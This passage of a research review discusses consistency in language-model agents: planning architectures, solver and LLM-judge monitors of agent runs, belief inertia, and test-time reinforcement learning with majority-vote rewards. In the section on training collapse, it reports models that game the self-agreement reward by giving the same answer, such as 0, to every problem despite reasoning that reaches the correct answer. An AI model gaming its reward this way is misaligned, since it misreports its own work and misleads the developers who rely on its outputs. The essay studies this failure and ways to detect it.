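*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) maps the design onto agents built around language models. The beliefs are the contents of the agent's working notes and long-term memory. The desires are the user's goals and limits such as a budget. The intentions are the current plan and pending calls to other software. The language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding software uses explicit rules to decide which to adopt.

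These rules apply at three points. An adoption filter decides whether a proposed plan becomes an intention. Before the agent commits to a hotel, for example, the filter might check that the trip still costs less than €800, or ask the user for approval. An execution monitor then checks whether the conditions behind the plan still hold, such as whether the flight is on time. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent replans and which signals trigger replanning. Reacting to every signal would make the agent switch plans too often to get much done, while reacting to very few would leave it working from old information.

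Nowaczyk's main example is an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a language model suggests a cause, such as recent fast charging in hot weather, and a series of tests. Other components compare the suggestion with known faults and simulate the proposed action. They allow only actions the operator can reverse, such as reducing the vehicle's power. If the evidence conflicts, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

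Nowaczyk argues that reliability comes mainly from this kind of structure. This is plausible for errors that a rule can describe in advance, such as overspending a budget. It is less plausible for errors in the information the rules use, because a filter given too low a hotel price can approve a plan that exceeds the budget.

### Checking stated beliefs with a logic solver

A monitor needs a way to detect conflicting beliefs. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* uses a solver to test whether each new answer could be true together with the known facts and all earlier answers. If it couldn't, the solver returns an "unsat core", a subset of the statements that can't all be true together. This narrows the search for the mistake but doesn't identify which statement is false.

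Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a similar check into a team of agents. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to three city districts from a fourth district that serves as the depot. Each district starts with a health score of 100. It loses 5 points in a turn when a resource falls below 20 units, and 10 points when a resource falls below 10. The team's score is the average health of the three districts after up to seven turns per agent.

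Suppose the food agent is in the depot and writes that it will deliver food to district 4 this turn. The rules allow an agent to deliver only where it is, so its statements conflict. The system handles this in four steps:

1. It translates the agent's written beliefs into logical statements.
2. A solver called Clingo checks them against the rules of the simulation and the agent's existing knowledge.
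3. If they conflict, the system searches for the smallest set of statements that causes the problem, and a language model explains the conflict in ordinary words.
4. The agent rewrites its beliefs and submits them again, with up to three attempts.

Kostka and Chudziak compared four versions of the team. One had no extra mechanisms, one wrote down its beliefs and had the solver check them, one predicted what the other agents would do, and one did both. They tested five models, all released in 2024 or earlier.

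The task results varied by model. GPT-4o did well in every version. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it had both the predictions of other agents' actions and the checked beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the predictions alone, and adding the checked beliefs made it worse. Kostka and Chudziak report that the solver prevented some logical errors, but that vague wording limited its usefulness because the solver can check only what the translation captures. They conclude that adding such mechanisms doesn't guarantee better performance.

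The experiment can't separate the solver's effect from the effect of writing beliefs down, because every agent that wrote down its beliefs also had them checked. Writing them down could help by organizing the agent's reasoning, or hurt by distracting a small model. The check can also miss false beliefs that are consistent with each other, as can the constraint solvers that repair stored beliefs. The agents can't see distant districts and rely on messages about them. If a message overstates district 4's food supply, the food agent's beliefs can be consistent while it delivers to the wrong place.

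### Judging whether actions follow the plan

An agent with consistent beliefs can still have a poor plan or fail to follow a good one. To detect such failures, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the record of an agent's run. "GPA" stands for goal, plan and action. They wrote separate instructions for several judges, each responsible for one kind of failure, rather than asking one judge to find them all.

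Six judges reviewed 59 test records of agents doing GAIA research tasks, in which human experts had already marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 267 of these errors (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%) and located at most 138 (49%). The difference was greatest for errors of low and medium impact. The six judges found 81% of the low-impact errors and 97% of the medium-impact ones, while the single judge found at most 30% and 44%.

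The table shows how each judge did on the test records. Some errors belong to more than one category.

| Judge | What it checks | Marked errors in its category | Share it found | Share of its reports that matched a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Each step follows from earlier information and instructions | 140 | 83% | 76% |
| Tool calling | The agent uses other software correctly and reads the results correctly | 128 | 97% | 88% |
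| Execution efficiency | The agent avoids needless steps | 119 | 93% | 76% |
| Tool selection | The agent chooses suitable software | 104 | 97% | 65% |
| Plan adherence | The actions follow the plan | 65 | 89% | 52% |
| Plan quality | The plan suits the goal | 14 | 71% | 37% |

The two judges that dealt directly with plans gave the most false alarms. Almost half of the reports from the plan-adherence judge, and nearly two-thirds of those from the plan-quality judge, matched no error the experts had marked. Jia and colleagues point out that the experts missed some errors, so some of these reports were probably right. The figures for the plan-quality judge are also rough, because that category had only 14 errors.

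The headline result of 95% needs similar caution. Six judges have more chances than one to find an error in each record, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Scores also depend on the standard for counting an error as found. The tool-calling judge scored 97% when people decided whether it had found an error, but 79% when an automated checker applied a stricter standard to the same instructions.

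The researchers also applied consistency pressure to the plan-quality judge, whose scores varied more than the other judges' when it scored the same record repeatedly. They used a program to rewrite its instructions until its scores varied less. Its agreement with itself rose from 0.63 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The program rewarded only stable scores, so this rise doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

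### Reasoning, decisions and actions

Besides departing from its plan, an agent may state a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or act differently from the decision it stated. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two inconsistencies separately in agents that played poker.

For each decision, the agent wrote down its equity, or estimated chance of winning, and the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after that cost is added. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. The agent then restated a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in). Finally, it stated its decision and acted.

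Actions almost always matched stated decisions, conflicting in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The problems arose before the models acted. Haiku's decisions matched the reference action, which a program calculated from simulated hands, only 62% of the time. The table breaks down the errors that Wang could classify.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
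| Action conflicted with the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Errors classified | 653 | 466 |
| Estimate of equity was more than 0.15 off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Agent misapplied the rule it had stated | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Decision was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one case where Haiku misapplied its rule, it estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise when equity was above 0.217, but Haiku only called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength". Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% were cautious in this way. A model that couldn't compare the numbers would have made mistakes in both directions.

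A monitor that compared actions only with stated decisions would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. One that compared decisions with the agent's own numbers and rule would have caught the misapplications, which made up 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. A developer could prevent these errors by having a program apply the rule. But neither monitor would detect a bad estimate, because a decision based on a wrong number can follow the rule exactly.

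The measured gap between decisions and actions also depends on how researchers identify the decisions. Wang first used a program that inferred them from phrases in the agents' free text. It flagged apparent conflicts in 26% of cases for Haiku and 22% for a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most were false positives, because agents often mention an action before rejecting it. When the agents stated each decision on a labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. DeepSeek's figure is less certain because the model included the labelled line in only 62% of its responses.

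Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of its hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The reference action comes from almost the same rule that Haiku was told to follow, so applying the rule more consistently was bound to raise agreement, and the rise doesn't show that consistency pressure improved accuracy. Wang did not judge the decisions by winnings. Some of Haiku's cautious calls may have been good poker, which would mean the rule was at fault.

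### Ignoring what an observation shows

Stronger commitment can also make an agent worse by keeping it consistent with its own mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one example, an agent looking for a knife sees one on a countertop but reasons that it still needs to find one, and searches elsewhere. The researchers describe this kind of neglect of what the agent has seen as a predominant feature of failed runs.

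To find out what the agents believed, the researchers collected 100 such cases and added a yes-or-no question to the record of each run, such as whether a key was in a box. They measured how strongly the model leaned toward each answer. Because a question's wording can itself favor yes or no, they subtracted the lean the model showed when it had no record of the run.

Before acting, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they formed a strong but wrong belief about what had happened. When they saw the result, this belief weakened a little but remained wrong. The researchers call this "belief inertia". They chose cases in which the agents had ignored an observation, so the measurements help explain such failures but don't show how often they occur.

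The researchers next added a description of the true situation to the record. The agents then held correct beliefs and completed many more of the tasks. This suggests they could act well once their beliefs were right, although the description may also have contained more information than the observation they had ignored.

An agent can't normally consult a description of the truth, so Wang, Leong and colleagues designed a procedure it can carry out alone. The agent writes what it expects its last action to have done, compares this with what it observes, and writes a new summary of its beliefs. In the knife example, it might expect the countertop to be empty, note a knife on it, and record that it has found the knife. The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with the procedure, on tasks unlike those used in training. ScienceWorld is a simulation of simple science experiments.

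| Agent | ALFWorld, household tasks | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 44.0% → 49.3% | 42.9% → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Success rates rose in all 54 comparisons across three simulations. The average gain was 3.3 percentage points when the researchers only changed the instructions and 10.4 when they trained small models to use the procedure. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. On ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 produced more reasoning text when it reflected on its work several times than when it used the procedure, but it succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%).

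However, the procedure both adds the comparison and replaces the full record of the run with a short summary. For Qwen2.5-3B, this reduced the text processed per task from about 1,213 tokens to 893, even though the agent wrote more at each step. Some of the benefit may come from removing old text that would otherwise mislead the agent.

This is one of the clearer cases where making a system more consistent also makes it more successful. The procedure brings beliefs into line with observations, which here come directly from the simulator. The researchers warn that beliefs may become unstable when observations are sparse, noisy or ambiguous, as search results often are.

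### Settling on an approach early

An agent can also go wrong before any observation contradicts it, by settling on a poor approach and gathering only the evidence that approach suggests. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, across runs. If the hidden states were similar at the fourth step, the runs had apparently settled on the same approach.

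When hidden states were more similar across runs of the same question, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. But the runs had often retrieved the same documents. Similarity in the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers accounted for it, hidden-state similarity added almost nothing to the prediction.

The measure also didn't separate good approaches from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.93 on 21 questions where it was usually wrong and mostly gave the same answer. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

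The researchers then told the agent, after the third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they also ran the agent with no added text and with a neutral passage of the same length.

| Addition after the third step | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

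The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral passage. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy didn't improve in either comparison. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction generally, because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments don't show an agent committing *too* soon. Showing that would require a run in which the agent encountered evidence against its approach and ignored it, and the researchers acknowledge they never observed this directly.

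### Building on earlier mistakes

A model's earlier words can cause its next error. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to answer yes or no before explaining. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave its factorization as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no.

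The researchers asked the models 1,500 questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. In separate conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So when explaining wrong answers, the models often made false claims despite having the information to avoid them. Asking them to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, it nearly always made a false claim that it could identify in a separate conversation.

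Those models are now old, but later ones can have a related weakness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. If "apple" is worth 12 and the total is 40, the model should answer 52 when the next word is "apple". The researchers marked each update separately, so if an earlier slip had left the total at 45, 57 would count as a correct update. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, but the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

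To find out why accuracy fell over time, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, which suggests that long histories weren't the only problem. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history but still got worse as the researchers added errors.

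The likely cause is the models' initial training to predict text, since the most probable continuation of a series full of mistakes may be another mistake. This can happen without added consistency pressure because the training already creates some.

Models that reason before each answer avoided the problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training had rewarded them for completing tasks, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. For models that don't reason first, removing the earlier history helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

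An agent can't always ignore its earlier work in this way. In the running-total task, a model can recalculate the total because the list and all the words remain available. But a booking agent's only record that the hotel confirmed a late arrival may be its own note. If the agent has already bought a ticket for the wrong Friday, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't undo the purchase, and it removes the information the agent needs to fix the mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) concerns this kind of case.

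### When an observation should end a plan

When new information contradicts an agent's plan, a lot can depend on whether the agent changes the plan or dismisses the information. Suppose a traveller's flight lands at 23:10, and the agent has planned for them to take the midnight train to the city, which costs €2. It then finds a notice saying that trains stop at 23:00 that night. It could reserve a car for €20. If it keeps the plan and there is no train, the traveller will have to pay €50 for a taxi.

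An agent could follow a rule of discarding any single observation that conflicts with its plan, or a rule of dropping any plan that a new observation contradicts. Both rules remove the contradiction, so either result would pass a consistency check.

Suppose there is normally a 10% chance that the midnight train won't run. The notice is on the rail operator's live page, which shows such a notice on 95% of the nights when the train isn't running and on 2% of the nights when it is. The probability that there is no train is then:

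(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

Keeping the plan now has an expected cost of 0.84 × €50 + 0.16 × €2, or about €42, so the agent should drop it and reserve the car. The rule that favours the plan would wrongly keep it, like the agent that keeps looking for a knife after it has seen one.

Suppose instead that the agent found the same claim in an undated forum post. Such posts are just as common when the train isn't running, but they also appear on 40% of the nights when it is running, because people complain about closures long after they end.

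| Source of the notice | Probability of no train | Expected cost of keeping the plan | Cost of reserving a car | Rule that favours the plan | Rule that favours the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's live page | 0.84 | €42 | €20 | Keeps the train (wrong) | Reserves the car (right) |
| Undated forum post | 0.21 | €12 | €20 | Keeps the train (right) | Reserves the car (wrong) |

With these prices, the agent should change its plan when the probability of no train exceeds 0.375. A reconsideration policy that uses this threshold leads to the right choice in both cases, but it needs an estimate of each source's reliability, which the agent can't get from the contradiction alone. After reading the forum post, the agent's best next step is to open the operator's page, which is free and could change the decision.

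## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can train a model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, which avoids taking a new vote on every question. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. The reward normally depends on a known right answer that someone has to supply. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known answer with the model's own majority answer, so the method needs only the questions. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that the researchers then use to test it.

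### How the method works

TTRL repeats five steps for each question:

1. The model answers the question many times. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. To save computation, the researchers used only 32 of the 64 responses here.
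5. The updated model answers the question again, and its new majority answer becomes the next pseudo-label.

The researchers used three sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
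| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics were large, and a model trained on one set of problems also improved on the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the same problems with the right answers. The gains on GPQA-Diamond were much smaller. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and dated from 2025 or earlier.

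### One question over many updates

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it five times per update. The right answer wins the majority vote 68% of the time if each response has a 0.6 probability of being right, and 32% of the time if that probability is 0.4. If the vote splits three to two, the average reward is 0.6, so the update treats each of the three winning responses as 0.4 better than average and each of the other two as 0.6 worse. This makes the winning answer more likely, whether or not it is right. A unanimous vote changes nothing, because every response has the average reward.

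The answer that wins one split vote is therefore more likely to win the next. In the table, each split vote multiplies the winning answer's odds by 1.5, and the right answer starts at 0.6.

| Split votes won by the right answer, minus those lost | Probability of the right answer | Chance that it wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.31 | 17% |
| −2 | 0.40 | 32% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 (start) | 0.60 | 68% |
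| +1 | 0.69 | 83% |
| +2 | 0.77 | 92% |
| +3 | 0.84 | 97% |

If training continues until one answer takes over, a right answer that starts with probability 0.6 wins about 80% of the time, and one that starts at 0.4 wins about 20%. With smaller steps, where each split vote multiplies the odds by about 1.11, these figures become 95% and 5%, because more votes contribute to the outcome. Training on a question works like a vote with far more than five samples, so the answer that was ahead at the start is very likely to win, even if it is wrong.

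### The early race between two answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to questions with many answers. They prove that in the simplest case, where each answer has its own separate score, the most likely answer's lead over every other answer grows on average. They also cite Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), who interpret TTRL as tilting the model toward its most common answer.

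Chance matters when two answers start close together. If the steps are small, the probability that the second answer overtakes the first is approximately:

chance that the runner-up wins = chance that σ × Y is greater than (initial gap / √step size)

The gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, Y is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and σ measures how much noise the votes add. In a simulation of one question with ten options and eight samples per update, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would double the right-hand side and reduce the runner-up's share of wins to about 15%. Smaller steps would therefore make the leader more likely to win, even if the runner-up was correct.

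In a real model, the scores of different answers depend on shared parameters, so an update that makes a trailing answer less likely can also make a leading one less likely. Hwang and colleagues found that a formula that ignored this effect predicted the outcomes badly unless they inflated the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. When they included the effect, they could predict before training began which answer the model would settle on for each question. They tested this with three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

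The researchers count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. Training continued for 300 steps on some sets of questions, and none of the 1,792 locked-in questions in those sets later switched to another answer. On hard questions, the winning answer is often wrong. Any attempt to correct a wrong majority therefore has to come early, while the leading answers are still close.

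### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Zuo and colleagues' trained models did better than a majority vote by the original models, which would have been impossible if training had only made them give the original models' most common answer to each question. On MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training.

Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that many rewards are right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts a model answers 15 twice, 12 once and seven other numbers once each. The pseudo-label is 15, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly earn 0, so only three of the ten rewards are wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, 37% of its pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were.

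That second figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, the only answer that becomes more likely is 15, which is wrong. The effect also depends on wrong answers being scattered. With two possible answers, a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward wrong. This may partly explain the small gains on GPQA-Diamond, which has only a few answer options per question.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a stronger explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A model trains on a batch of questions at once, and each update adds up the questions' separate pushes on the shared parameters. The researchers found that a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, they calculated that the first batch's combined update would improve the model on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority answer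 was wrong.

Wrong labels mostly cancel out if they push in unrelated directions. Suppose 70 questions have right labels that each push one unit in the same direction, and 30 have wrong labels that each push one unit in a random direction. The right labels add up to 70 units, and the wrong ones add up to about √30, or 5.5. If the wrong labels all pushed the same way, they would add up to 30.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues deliberately made some rewards wrong and compared the resulting updates with those from correct rewards. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

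| Source of the wrong rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random changes | 20% | 1.01 |
| Changes chosen by response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Changes chosen by response length | 31% | −0.13 |

Whether the errors were related mattered much more than how many there were. The majority vote's errors were about as unrelated as random errors, and its updates pointed in the same direction as the correct updates on all five models tested.

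Even so, training with correct rewards gave better final results. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with correct rewards. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model. They also found that errors from successive steps were not quite independent and built up slightly faster than random errors would.

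### When the gains stop

Other researchers found that longer training can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the right answers.

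On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. The model trained with correct answers kept improving, but the self-rewarded model's accuracy fell sharply as its self-assigned reward suddenly rose. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

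With 16 problems per step, the decline began after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen all 17,398 once. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps of 256 problems, or about 5,100 problems, so their favourable results don't cover the period when this collapse occurred. Their theory suggests why the collapse is so damaging. Once a model starts giving the same answer to every question, its errors push training in the same direction, and larger batches no longer cancel them.

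*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority rewards, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. All its responses agreed, so they earned the full reward.

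The model could still solve these problems, but it had learned in training not to report the solutions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. A developer could detect this without knowing any right answers, by checking whether unrelated questions got the same answer. A model that settled on a different wrong answer for each question would be much harder to detect.

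Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, improved without later failing. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics, although Zuo and colleagues had raised its MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 61.6%. Zuo and colleagues had trained it on the test problems, while Rahman and colleagues trained it on one set of problems and tested it on others.

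Training on a small test set may also be more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy quickly levelled off but did not collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer per problem, after which every response earns the same reward and the updates stop. The improvement over a majority vote by the untrained model was fairly small, though it was larger on larger test sets.

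### What the remedies change

Some remedies prevent the collapse but don't correct wrong majority answers. Shafayat and colleagues showed that a developer can set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, along with their correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough to find the peak.

They also tried using fixed pseudo-labels, all generated by the original model, so that the model couldn't earn a higher reward by changing the majority answer. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model produced much less of the improvement that correct rewards would give than fresh labels did, even though they were nearly as accurate. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the model learns.

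A third option is to train only on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most often. The model was still stable after three passes through them, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on the full set with correct answers. Choosing problems this way needs no outside labels, but it leaves out the problems on which the model has the most to learn.

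Other methods try to make the votes more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of a wrong vote. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, a vote goes wrong only by bad luck, and taking 65 samples instead of five would reduce the risk to about 5%. If the probability is 0.4, the model prefers a wrong answer, and with 65 samples the vote would be wrong about 95% of the time. The researchers say a wrong preference generally can't be identified without outside information, so their method addresses only bad luck. It makes smaller changes to the model when a vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest existing version of TTRL in 24 of 30 comparisons.

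*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a stricter rule that treats an answer as right only if a strong consensus supports it, and also marks some answers as wrong. This reduces the harm from narrow votes, but a wrong answer with a strong majority can still pass. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most of these methods still rely on how often the model gives each answer.

Zhang and colleagues use the reasoning as well. They measure how early and how steadily each line of reasoning points to its final answer, and reward the answers whose reasoning does so earliest and most steadily. In the sucrose example, the reasoning pointed to 68.4 until the last moment, so an answer of 0 should score poorly. With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 51.8% when trained with correct answers. However, the method would also reward a wrong answer when a mistaken assumption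 at the start leads the reasoning steadily toward it.

Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before it began rewarding itself. They trained a basic version of Llama 3.2 3B on worked solutions to about 43,500 mathematics problems, all with correct final answers, and it could then improve with majority rewards. It improved more when they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't work. This remedy goes furthest toward correcting the model's preferences. It does so by adding outside knowledge, as the most successful repairs to stored beliefs did.

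### New ability or better use of existing ability

A model can become more accurate by learning to solve new problems or by more consistently solving problems it already got right some of the time. Researchers can distinguish these by comparing the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote among several answers. If training only makes the most common answer more frequent, single answers will become more accurate but the vote won't.

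Wilson and colleagues found mostly the second kind of improvement. After 20 steps with majority rewards, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points. With correct rewards, the gains were 26.2 and 9.9 points.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below Zuo and colleagues' limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it averaged 624 tokens and got 71.2% right. It could probably already solve many of them but failed to finish or to state the answer clearly. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain on these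 models doesn't prove that agreement was a useful signal.

There is some evidence that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself does more than reinforce the answers it already favors. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the unchanged model would produce. Training on other problems must have helped, though the model may already have reached the right answers occasionally. The benefits shrank as problems got harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

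Training a model to make better use of its existing ability is still valuable if people use the model often enough that the compute saved on repeated sampling exceeds the compute used for training.

### From short answers to multi-step agents

Zuo, Shafayat, Rahman, Wilson and their colleagues all used self-contained questions whose final answers a program could compare. Zuo and colleagues list agent tasks as future work, so their gains in mathematics are only indirect evidence about agents.

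Booking the Lisbon trip would raise problems that these questions avoid. Several flights may suit the traveller, and rewarding only the most common choice would teach the agent to avoid the others. *MS-TTRL* addresses this problem for questions with several correct answers, which training has to preserve. An agent also takes many steps, and if the reward depends only on the final booking, a run can earn it despite a needless or unsafe action along the way.

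An agent's errors may also be more similar to one another than a model's errors in mathematics are. Mehta's search agents sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a question repeatedly, and training on majority rewards would make such answers more frequent. If an agent misreads "Friday" the same way in every booking request, the wrong labels will all push the model in a similar direction. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a larger batch of requests would not cancel that error.

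## Finding answers without labels by maximizing coherence

Majority rewards use a model's repeated answers to the same question. Other methods that need no labels measure how well its answers to different questions fit together, and treat the best-fitting set as correct. Their designers assume that a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about what is true, and that the remaining problem is to elicit it. These methods would be most useful for tasks that people can't check reliably.

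### A claim and its negation

A language model may state something that conflicts with what it has learned, for instance because the prompt contains false statements. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which ignores the model's words and reads its hidden states instead. The method shows the model a claim, such as "the museum opens on Mondays", and then the claim's negation. Using many such pairs, it trains a probe, a simple formula that converts hidden states into a probability. If the probe gives p to the claim and q to its negation, the training minimizes this loss, as Hess and Levine state it:

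loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term measures incoherence, since p and q should add up to 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, and it penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Training the probe requires no labels showing which answers are correct.

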